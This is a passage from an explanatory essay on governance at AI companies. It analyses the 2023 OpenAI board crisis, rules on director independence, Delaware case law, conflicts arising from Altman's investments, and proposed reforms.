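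Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea of a merger with Anthropic. He recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, and that Toner seemed the most supportive. The Marketing AI Institute reported that Toner disputed his account on social media after the transcript appeared. It also wrote that Sutskever had said she suggested the merger, but in the transcript he says he did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach.

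OpenAI's lawyer used the deposition to suggest that Toner had personal ties to Anthropic. She asked about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky's role there, and his marriage to Daniela Amodei. She also raised an article Toner had published in October 2023, which Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic. He had considered it close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director and had at one point supported asking her to leave the board. Weeks later he voted with her to remove Altman, so the four directors were not a settled group of allies.

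When the directors considered a merger with Anthropic, the board needed someone who could run a frontier AI lab immediately. The Amodeis had held senior posts at OpenAI and shared the directors' concern about advanced AI, so a director who had never met them could have thought of calling Anthropic. The links among Toner, Karnofsky and the Amodeis may have made it easier to arrange a call on a weekend, but they do little to explain why the directors considered a merger.

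Sutskever did not know what the practical obstacles were. Microsoft may have been one, because it had the right to approve mergers and would have had little reason to let a company backed by Google and Amazon take over its main AI partner. The failed talks left the directors with fewer ways to keep OpenAI running without Altman.

### What the formal rules and incentives explain

Under the three-step test, the dismissal needs only a modest explanation. The four directors used their formal right to remove the chief executive. They believed Altman had repeatedly misled them about matters they were supposed to supervise. Many boards would at least have considered replacing him, regardless of their members' friendships or quarrels.

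The way the directors dismissed Altman is harder to explain. They gave him no chance to respond, told Microsoft minutes beforehand and prepared no detailed account for employees. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced "in board matters". Fear of Altman's influence probably mattered too, since a longer inquiry would have given him time to find out and rally support.

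The same directors also had the formal right to refuse his return. According to Sutskever, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not come back, and Toner replied that this could be consistent with the mission. Murati told Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". If these accounts are accurate, the threat of a mass departure did not immediately persuade the board, although most boards would have given in.

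The board's eventual retreat is unsurprising, since the staff had threatened to leave and Sutskever had changed sides. The remaining questions are why so many employees united behind Altman within three days, and why two of the people who had done most to document complaints about him joined them.

### Four explanations for the reversal

Each explanation makes different predictions about the employees, Sutskever and Murati.

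| Explanation | Employees | Sutskever | Murati |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal loyalty to Altman | Protest at once, even at a cost to themselves | Would not vote to dismiss him | Defends him from the start |
| The pending share sale | Support whoever can revive the sale | Changes sides once his shares are at risk | Changes sides once the sale is in doubt |
| Microsoft's money and computing power | Threaten to leave once Microsoft offers jobs | Gives way once Microsoft can take the staff | Follows Microsoft's lead |
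| The board's failure to explain itself | Demand reasons, and calm down if they get good ones | Holds firm, because he knows the reasons | Holds firm, because she supplied much of the evidence |

The Friday resignations are the best evidence that personal loyalty explains the support for Altman. Pachocki and the others left before Microsoft had publicly offered anyone a job, and they put valuable shares at risk. Even so, leading researchers could expect other offers, and some may have assumed that Altman would start a new company. In his memo, Sutskever also alleged that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how OpenAI would be run, so disagreements over who led research may have affected which side people took.

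The letter is much weaker evidence of loyalty, because employees could sign it without having to leave. If the board gave in, those who signed would keep their jobs and shares. Once most employees had signed, anyone who refused risked being left at a nearly empty company.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of OpenAI's employees felt personally loyal to Altman. If 99% of the loyal employees signed the letter, and 95% of the others signed to protect their jobs and shares, about 97% would have signed overall, which is close to what happened. But knowing that a particular employee signed would raise the probability that they were loyal from 50% to only 51%. If 5% of the loyal employees and 0.5% of the others had resigned on Friday night, knowing that an employee resigned would raise that probability to 91%. A few early resignations can therefore be stronger evidence of loyalty than 750 signatures.

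Sutskever and Murati probably did not support Altman's return out of loyalty to him. Both had complained about him for a long time, and Sutskever had voted to dismiss him. Friendship with Brockman is more likely to have influenced Sutskever, who had officiated at Brockman's wedding in 2019. Brockman's wife reportedly pleaded with Sutskever at the office to reconsider. Her appeal may have affected when he changed his mind, but by then he had other strong reasons to do so.

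OpenAI was about to let employees sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a valuation of about $86 billion. Thrive reportedly paused the deal within hours of Altman's dismissal and suggested that it would go ahead only if he returned. This gave employees a financial reason to want him back, even if they had never met him.

Microsoft put the cost of absorbing OpenAI's team at about $25 billion, including the value of shares employees would give up. That averages more than $32 million for each of the 770 employees, although a small number of early and senior staff probably held much of the value.

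Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, texted that the cost would be $25 billion, or $29 billion if it included Sutskever's vested shares. Heath infers from this that Sutskever held about $4 billion of stock. Sutskever testified that on the Saturday after the dismissal he was not concerned about losing the stock, and his lawyer told him not to state its value. He had the same stake when he signed the termination document, but he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way", and by Monday he knew that they did.

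He said he withdrew his support for the dismissal because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed". Its collapse would also have wiped out most of his fortune, so the timing does not show whether he was protecting the company's work, his money or both. The trial coverage gives no comparable figure for Murati's shares.

Josh Kushner, who runs Thrive, had known Altman for years and took his side, but his friendship is hard to separate from his financial interest. Even without a friendship, an investor who had valued OpenAI with Altman in charge would have had good reason to pause after his sudden dismissal.

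Microsoft's job offer made it much safer for OpenAI's employees to leave, which made their threat to resign more convincing. The 770 people could move to an employer with enough money and chips to continue their work. The offer did not start the revolt, because employees had begun threatening to resign before Nadella announced it on Sunday night.

Nadella had business reasons to help Altman. GeekWire reported that he told the court Microsoft had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI". He also feared that the staff would leave for competitors. According to Courthouse News, he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new AI company or joining Google or Musk. Nadella and Altman had worked together for years, which made it easy for them to text each other several times a day. But Nadella would have had to respond in much the same way to protect Microsoft's investment even if he had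 disliked Altman.

This explanation fits Murati fairly well. She stayed in close touch with Nadella and Scott, hoped Nadella could reverse the decision, and asked him for a public statement of support so that OpenAI would not lose researchers "to Demis or Elon" (Google DeepMind or Musk's xAI). She may have been following Microsoft's lead, or using its help for her own goal of keeping the team together.

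Nadella said he never received a specific explanation for Altman's dismissal beyond the board's statement about his lack of candour, and he called the board's handling "amateur city". Investors and employees had even less information. The board issued another statement on Sunday about Altman's "lack of transparency", but gave no examples. Giving examples could have exposed Sutskever and Murati as the main sources, though the directors could have described the disputed safety reviews without publishing the memo.

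Murati and Sutskever both changed sides even though they knew the board's reasons. Murati testified that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, but on Sunday she told Altman that the directors had gone through all their reasons with her. She may have wanted a justification that would convince employees rather than herself. The board's silence affected her and Sutskever only indirectly, by helping the revolt grow until they feared for the company.

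The four explanations depend on one another. The board's silence gave employees no reason to accept a costly decision, the paused share sale made it costlier, and Microsoft offered them another place to work. The early resignations then showed employees who were unsure about Altman that others were serious about leaving.

### The law firm's review

The new directors agreed to commission an inquiry into the dismissal, and a committee of Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion and that its public statement accurately described its decision and reasons. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", according to OpenAI's summary.

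WilmerHale attributed the crisis to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board. Taylor told reporters that the breakdown also involved Brockman, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024). The firm found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. They had expected his removal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

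OpenAI's summary says that concerns about product safety did not cause the dismissal. This seems to conflict with McCauley's testimony, since three of the six incidents she described concerned safety reviews. The directors may have worried more that Altman had given them wrong information about OpenAI's safety reviews than that a particular model was dangerous. But these two worries are more closely connected than the summary suggests, because a board needs reliable information about safety reviews to supervise safety.

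Altman had proposed the two directors who oversaw the inquiry into him, Taylor and Summers. His plan on 21 November was for Taylor to handle the investigation. McCauley testified that she had doubted Taylor could be impartial. She recalled, hesitantly, that Taylor had told D'Angelo in an earlier interview for a board seat that he had known Altman for a very long time and had many connections to him. If so, Taylor had been open about a possible conflict. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to question either man's independence.

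The inquiry would have been better if someone chosen by neither side had supervised it and published a longer report. WilmerHale briefed the committee several times but reportedly never wrote a full report. Taylor has defended the review as thorough and independent and said the briefings made a written report unnecessary. Without a written report, outsiders cannot tell whether a long acquaintance affected which questions the investigators asked or how the committee used the answers.

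### How much personal ties add

Personal ties probably had their clearest effect before the dismissal. Sutskever waited months to act because he thought too many directors were friendly with Altman. He said so under oath after leaving the company. He may have misjudged those directors, but his belief still affected when he acted.

Personal ties seem to have had a smaller effect on Altman's return. Even if he had had no close friends at OpenAI, its employees would still have stood to lose a share sale, received no explanation for his dismissal and had a safe offer from Microsoft. Most of them would probably have signed the letter eventually. But without the first resignations and a chief executive people were willing to follow, the revolt might have taken weeks, giving the board time to explain itself or appoint a stronger replacement.

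Altman's relationships also helped him negotiate his return. He could reach Nadella directly and suggest directors he already knew. Some of that access came from his former job, since any chief executive of OpenAI would have known Microsoft's leaders. But they were still asking him who should sit on the board on Tuesday, after he had lost the job.

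## How law and company rules treat personal ties

Tasha McCauley recalled hearing that Bret Taylor had known Sam Altman for a very long time before becoming OpenAI's chair. Even if this was true, most company rules would have let Taylor count as an independent director, meaning one without ties that would bias a decision, because those rules deal mainly with money, jobs and close family. Friendship usually matters only if someone sues and a judge decides it was strong enough to affect a particular decision.

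### Independence under stock exchange rules

Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed in November 2026, normally requires independent directors to make up a majority of a company's board. Under its rules, a director is not independent if any of the following was true in the past three years:

- The director worked for the company.
- The director received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve months, apart from board fees.
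- A close relative was one of its executives.
- The director was a partner, executive or controlling owner of a business that paid the company, or received from it, more than 5% of the recipient's revenue or $200,000, whichever is higher.

For any other tie, the board decides whether the relationship would interfere with the director's judgement. It can consider friendship, but it has no standard questions to ask about it, and few directors like telling a colleague that he is too close to the boss.

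Nasdaq counts anyone who shares an executive's home as family, except domestic employees, but it does not count former housemates. By this test, Paul Christiano would not be Dario Amodei's family today, although the two once lived in the same house.

In its registration statement filed in October 2026, Anthropic describes itself as a "controlled company". Nasdaq defines this as a company in which a single person or group holds more than half the votes for directors. Such a company does not need a majority of independent directors or independent committees for pay and nominations, but it still needs an independent audit committee.

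Nasdaq justifies the exemption on the grounds that majority owners have the right to choose directors and make important decisions. That reasoning suits a family business better than it suits Anthropic, where trustees with no money at stake and founders who also run the company hold most of the votes. Anthropic may still choose to meet the ordinary standards, but its shareholders cannot require it to.

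### Friends who count as independent

In *It Pays to Have Friends* (2009), Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim measured social ties between directors and chief executives, which the conventional test leaves out. They studied the 100 largest American companies on *Fortune*'s list from 1996 to 2005. For each director, they checked for things in common with the chief executive, including military service, university, home region, academic subject, industry and mutual acquaintances. They counted a director as socially tied to the chief executive if the two had at least two of these in common.

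By the conventional test, 87% of the boards were independent, but only 62% still were when Hwang and Kim also ruled out social ties. Chief executives whose boards passed both tests earned about $3.3 million a year less than those whose boards passed only the conventional one. Their pay also followed the company's performance more closely, and their boards were more likely to replace them when performance was poor.

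The study supports the idea that directors without financial or family ties can still be too lenient. It does not prove that social ties caused the higher pay, because a powerful chief executive might both attract similar directors and win a larger salary. Hwang and Kim also measured common background rather than friendship. Their test would be little use at an AI lab, where most technically qualified directors share an academic subject and an industry with the chief executive.

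### Friendship in the Delaware courts

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. A company's directors normally decide whether it should sue someone who has harmed it, even if that person is one of them. Shareholders who want to sue on the company's behalf must usually show that at least half of the directors could not judge the claim impartially. In these cases, Delaware judges have had to decide how much a friendship affects a director's impartiality.

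In Beam v. Stewart, a shareholder in the company Martha Stewart controlled wanted to sue her for harming it by selling her own shares in another company. The shareholder alleged that directors moved in Stewart's social circles, had attended the same wedding and called her a friend. In 2004 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that these ties were not enough to cast doubt on the directors' independence. The shareholder needed facts suggesting that a director would rather risk his or her own reputation than the relationship with Stewart.

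A lower Delaware court had taken weaker ties more seriously in the 2003 Oracle case. Shareholders accused several of Oracle's leaders, including chief executive Larry Ellison, of trading on inside information. Oracle asked two directors, both Stanford professors, to investigate, and they recommended dropping the case. One of the accused was also a Stanford professor and had taught one of the investigators. Another of the accused was a major Stanford donor, and Ellison had given money to the university and considered giving much more.

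The judge, Leo Strine, thought the investigators would find it hard to accuse a colleague or a benefactor of their university, so he let the lawsuit continue. He did not accuse them of dishonesty or find that they stood to gain.

The two cases came out differently partly because the burden of proof fell on different sides. Oracle's committee had to prove that it was independent, while Beam had to show that Stewart's directors were not, and she had to do so before the court would let her demand their private documents. If the evidence about a friendship is evenly balanced, the side with the burden loses. Friends rarely leave a clear record of how much they would do for each other, so the burden often decides the case.

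Later plaintiffs succeeded by finding more specific facts. In a 2016 case about the games company Zynga, the Delaware Supreme Court doubted the independence of a director who co-owned a private plane with the controlling shareholder, because owning a plane together suggested a close friendship.

### Musk's pay at Tesla

The most detailed recent ruling on directors' friendships concerned Elon Musk's 2018 pay plan at Tesla, worth up to $55.8 billion. McCormick (2024), in *Tornetta v. Musk*, ruled that Musk controlled Tesla for the purposes of that plan, although he owned only 21.9% of it. The judge relied partly on his ties to the people who were supposed to negotiate with him:

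- Ira Ehrenpreis, who chaired the pay committee, had known him for 15 years.
- Antonio Gracias had done business with him for more than 20 years and regularly went on holiday with his family.
- Todd Maron, Tesla's general counsel, had been his divorce lawyer and carried messages between him and the committee.

Ehrenpreis testified that "we were not on different sides of things". BNN Bloomberg reported that Gracias and his firm had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in Musk's other companies, and that Musk and his brother had invested in the firm. McCormick based her finding on business ties and friendship together, so the ruling does not show how she would have judged the holidays alone.

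Tesla had told shareholders that important directors were independent. McCormick found that this was inaccurate, so the shareholders had approved Musk's pay plan without the facts they needed, and the defendants still had to prove that the plan was fair. The defendants argued that Musk would receive about 6% more of Tesla only if he added $600 billion to its value. McCormick answered that nobody had asked whether Tesla needed the plan to keep him, and she cancelled it.

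On 19 December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored the plan. The court reasoned that cancelling it was unfair because Musk had already done the work and that could not be undone (Holland & Knight, 2025). The shareholder received $1 in damages.

Wilson Sonsini's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of Elon Musk’s Pay Package* notes that the justices did not address the rulings on liability. Bell, Kristy and Grasso write in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Rescission* that the decision leaves many questions about controlling shareholders and directors unanswered. McCormick's findings about Musk's friends therefore remain on the record, but the Supreme Court neither approved nor rejected them. In an earlier case about Tesla's purchase of SolarCity, the Delaware courts listed the effect of personal relationships among directors as "arguably unsettled", and it remains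 so.

### Delaware's 2025 change to the law

Senate Bill 21 became law in Delaware in March 2025, before the appeal ended. Some companies had begun to leave the state, and Holland & Knight describes the bill as an attempt to stop others from following.

The new law gives more weight to the stock exchange test. If a listed company's board finds that a director meets the test, a judge must now presume that the director has no disqualifying interest or relationship in any deal to which the director is not a party. A shareholder can overcome the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts". Nomination by someone with an interest in the deal is not enough by itself.

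The law also makes it harder to treat a minority shareholder as a controller. The shareholder must now hold at least a third of the votes and have power over management. Musk's 21.9% stake in Tesla would have been well below that threshold.

Anthropic's listing brought it within these rules. A shareholder who believed that one of its directors was too close to the Amodeis would need detailed facts about the relationship to get past the early stages of a lawsuit. But the same law narrowed the records that shareholders can normally inspect before suing, mostly to formal documents such as board minutes and directors' independence questionnaires, which seldom contain evidence of a friendship.

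Companies benefit from the greater certainty, because directors who fear a lawsuit over every connection may avoid useful but risky decisions. But the legislature has made courts start from a test that hardly covers friendship.

### The attorneys general's conditions for OpenAI

OpenAI is not listed on a stock exchange, so no exchange's independence test applies to it yet. Its independence rules come mainly from the conditions that state officials set for its October 2025 restructuring.

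The California Attorney General required a majority of the company's directors to be independent. Independent directors cannot be employees or managers, or have any "relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment". This wording is broad enough to cover an old friendship or a shared home. However, the board decides who qualifies, so the directors assess one another's independence.

Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* compared this standard with OpenAI's list of independent non-profit directors, which included Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Larry Summers. Taylor also runs Sierra, which sells AI chatbots to businesses. He told Fortune (2024) that he saw no inherent conflict and would withdraw from discussions whenever the two companies' interests might overlap. A board could reasonably accept that promise, but it would be relying on Taylor to notice the overlap.

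Only independent directors can sit on the committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations and governance. This rule is stricter than Nasdaq's requirements for Anthropic, where Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee.

The attorneys general also obtained ways to monitor OpenAI. Members of the OpenAI Foundation's mission committee must be available to meet California officials twice a year, and senior managers quarterly. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to certain changes in the company's charter, and it must pay for experts the Attorney General hires to review them. Delaware will also receive advance notice of significant governance changes, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

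These officials can ask questions that an ordinary outsider cannot, which may be the most useful part of the agreements. But neither set of published conditions requires OpenAI to list its directors' personal ties or explain why it considers someone independent. Outside lawyers and the chief compliance officer, who is a company employee, train the directors each year on their duties, including when they should oppose the company.

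### Disclosing deals with insiders and their families

US securities rules require a public company to disclose related-person transactions. These are deals worth more than $120,000 in which a director, an executive, a large shareholder or a close relative of one of them has a material interest. The company must name the person, explain the interest, give an approximate value and describe how it approves such deals. When a company first lists, its prospectus must disclose these deals for roughly the previous three years.

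A job can count as a related-person transaction. Holden Karnofsky's job at Anthropic counts if it pays more than the rule's threshold, because his wife is the company's president. Anthropic was still private when it hired him, so it did not have to tell the public. Mathews and Goldman reported that he had recently updated his LinkedIn profile to show the job.

Investors learn about the relationship and the money from this kind of disclosure, but not whether the company considered anyone else or who decided on the salary, which would be better evidence about favouritism.

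The rule covers investors who hold more than 5% of a class of voting shares. Amazon's and Google's large stakes in Anthropic carry no general vote, so the rule might not cover some future deals with them. Investors might still learn about those deals, because a separate rule requires companies to publish their most important contracts. Rijo found the terms of Anthropic's supplier deals among the 33 exhibits to its filing.

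The definition of family excludes friends, former colleagues and former housemates. It also excludes two people with a child together unless they marry or share a household. A relationship like the one between Shivon Zilis and Musk could therefore go undisclosed even at a listed company, unless it involved a deal in which one of them had an interest for some other reason.

### Altman's investments

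Altman owns no shares in OpenAI directly, but he has large stakes in companies that do business with it. Musk's lawyers showed the jury a list of nine such companies, with the value of his stake in each at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The table shows the companies in which his stakes are best documented.

| Company | Altman's stake | Reported dealings with OpenAI |
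|---|---|---|
| Helion, nuclear fusion | $1.7 billion | A 2024 agreement on future electricity |
| Stripe, payments | $633 million | A business deal |
| Retro Biosciences, longevity drugs | $258 million | A business deal |
| Cerebras, AI chips | $3.2 million | A $10 billion computing deal |
| Reddit, social media | Sold by the end of 2025; more than $600 million when Reddit listed in 2024 | A $200 million data deal |

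Helion raises the most serious questions. Altman was friends with its founders and first invested in 2015. He chaired its board until March 2026 and owns about a third of the company. He testified that he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion, and that he vouched for it as a good deal.

Companies usually handle such a conflict through recusal, in which the person discloses the interest and leaves the decision to directors who have none. Altman testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" in the 2024 deal and did not sign the agreement. Asked what recusal meant in practice, he said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", GeekWire reported. He added that OpenAI had never bought power from Helion. A Helion spokesperson also said Altman had recused himself, and that he left Helion's board so the companies could explore future partnerships.

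This kind of recusal does not cover the early stages of a deal. Altman could suggest Helion, praise it and make energy a priority for OpenAI before stepping aside. He acknowledged that he spends "a huge percentage" of his time securing energy and computing power for OpenAI. Even if he stays out of the meeting, the employees who assess Helion know that their chief executive owns a large part of it.

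The House Oversight Committee, citing press reports, wrote in a letter that Altman had later proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion. Reuters put Helion's existing valuation at $5.4 billion. At the proposed valuation, Altman's stake would have been worth more than $10 billion on paper. According to the letter, some employees avoided a Slack channel about the investment because they feared their comments might end up in court.

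OpenAI declined to invest in Altman's company Helion, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Shopifreaks' *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment in companies* (2026). It instead obtained rights to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035, and Helion used this deal to attract other investors. If this account is accurate, someone at OpenAI was willing to refuse Altman's company an investment, the larger favour. But even an option to buy electricity can raise the value of a company that has no revenue.

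Altman took a more active part in the Reddit deal. He said the deal grew out of mediation under the threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to be involved because he knew the most about it. Other people were in the room, and the board was to approve the final terms. Musk's lawyer called the arrangement an "obvious conflict", while Altman called it "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal". Negotiating a deal and leaving only the approval to others is a fairly weak form of recusal, though the board may have had a good reason to want him there.

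Handing a decision to someone else does not remove a conflict of interest if that person also has a stake in the outcome. According to the House committee's letter, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, holds stakes in two startups that Altman has backed and a share of Altman's family fund. If Altman left a decision about one of those startups to Brockman, the conflict would remain. The letter does not allege that this happened.

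PYMNTS's *Sam Altman’s Investments Face Scrutiny From Oversight Committee* reports that Altman rejects the accusation of self-dealing and that Taylor defended him in testimony. Altman's lack of OpenAI shares does not reduce the problem, because an executive who owns much more of the supplier than of the customer gains more when the customer overpays.

Ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission in May 2026 to examine OpenAI's documents before any listing. OpenAI submitted draft listing papers the next month, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). These drafts are confidential at first, but OpenAI would have to publish a prospectus before selling shares. Investors could then see a list of Altman's relevant deals without a lawsuit, but the list would not have to include his friendship with Helion's founders.

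### The ban on interlocking boards

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US competition law from 1914, bans some interlocks, in which one person serves as a director or officer of two competing corporations. It applies to corporations above set sizes, with exceptions for those that compete only a little. The government does not have to show that the director passed on a secret or that prices rose. The usual remedy is for the director to resign.

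The law covers only competitors, which makes it an awkward fit for AI, where a partner can become a rival within months. If that happens after a director's appointment, the law allows the director up to a year to leave. Reid Hoffman sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Microsoft when the companies were mainly partners, but Microsoft later named OpenAI as a competitor in its annual report. In 2022, the year before he left OpenAI's board, Hoffman also co-founded Inflection, which was building a chatbot.

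Microsoft received an observer's seat on OpenAI's board after Altman's return in November 2023. An observer can attend meetings and see documents but cannot vote. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership, and said the new board had made enough progress.

Musk alleged in his lawsuit that Hoffman's two seats and Microsoft's observer violated section 8. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice told the court that the ban can cover observers and that a resignation does not automatically end a claim. They took no position on whether Microsoft or OpenAI had broken the law. The 2026 trial concerned other claims, so the jury did not consider the question.

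In November 2026 the delivery company DoorDash's $17 billion agreement to buy its rival Instacart drew attention to interlocks in which two directors represent the same investor. Alfred Lin, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, sits on DoorDash's board, and another Sequoia partner, Ravi Gupta, is Instacart's lead independent director. Garfinkle (2026), in *The $17 billion DoorDash-Instacart deal puts a spotlight on a16z*, quotes the Stanford law scholar Mark Lemley's warning that such directors may discourage competition or encourage a merger that ends it.

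Lin and Gupta are different people, so the dispute is about whether section 8 treats their firm as the "person" serving on both boards. The Department of Justice was reportedly already investigating Andreessen Horowitz over a similar arrangement. The department was also reportedly going to review the DoorDash deal, which does not mean that Sequoia or its partners did anything wrong.

Lemley, Rory Van Loo and Lane Miles studied more than 75,000 companies and found 1,777 cases of one person sitting on the boards of two direct competitors, and 4,632 cases of two people from the same investment firm sitting on rival boards. If the ban covers only individuals, it does not apply to most of these interlocks. Some of them arise because venture firms specialise in an industry and want experienced partners on their companies' boards, not because anyone plans to limit competition.

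Even a broad reading of the ban would not cover an investor who owns shares in two rivals but has no board seat at either. Sequoia has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. The ban also does not cover friends who sit on competing boards, or advice sent by text message, such as the advice Microsoft executives gave Altman about OpenAI's next directors.

### Proposed remedies and their costs

The simplest proposal is for directors to disclose long friendships, past shared homes and joint investments with executives, as well as financial and family ties. Britain's corporate governance code already goes a little further than Nasdaq's rules. It treats significant links between directors through other companies as a possible threat to independence, and a company that still calls such a director independent must explain why.

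Publishing every connection would invade people's privacy and produce lists too long to interpret. Disclosure might also make people less careful. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this, they suggested even higher values, and the estimators did not discount the advice enough.

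Directors know one another better than the strangers in that experiment did, but the result is still a reason not to rely on disclosure alone. A lab could instead have directors report close ties privately to a committee, and publish a tie only when it bears on a decision. The committee would need at least one member from outside the directors' circle of friends.

If outsiders nominated candidates for the board, the shortlist would depend less on whom the directors know. Italy requires listed companies to reserve at least one board seat for a candidate whom minority shareholders propose. At an AI lab, minority investors might choose someone who cares more about profit, so a university or a public body could suggest names instead. But whoever controls the nominating body could use it to influence the lab. An outsider whom the other directors distrust may also learn very little, but one such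 seat seems worth trying.

Staggered terms also stop a founder or an investor from filling a board with allies at once. Anthropic's board will adopt them if the founders' special share disappears. Staggered terms let experienced directors teach new ones, but they also protect poor directors. Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen found in 2005 that American companies with staggered boards were worth less, while Martijn Cremers and colleagues (2017) found little evidence that staggering itself reduced value. Fixed terms would not have kept OpenAI's board in place in 2023, because its directors agreed to resign.

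A cooling-off period would delay moves from overseeing a lab to working for it, such as those of Fidji Simo and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Nasdaq already makes former employees wait three years before they can count as independent directors, but it has no equivalent rule for directors who become employees. If a one-year wait deterred good candidates, a lab could pay former trustees during that year. The lab would occasionally lose a person it badly wanted to hire, or leave a job open.

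None of these measures would have dealt with Altman's conflict over Helion. OpenAI would need to require recusal from the start of a deal, so that someone with no stake decides whether to approach Helion and which alternatives to compare it with. The staff involved would report to that person, or to a committee of directors, until they finished. This would slow some deals and deprive OpenAI of Altman's knowledge of fusion, although he could still answer written questions. The delay seems reasonable for contracts that could add billions of dollars to a chief executive's fortune.
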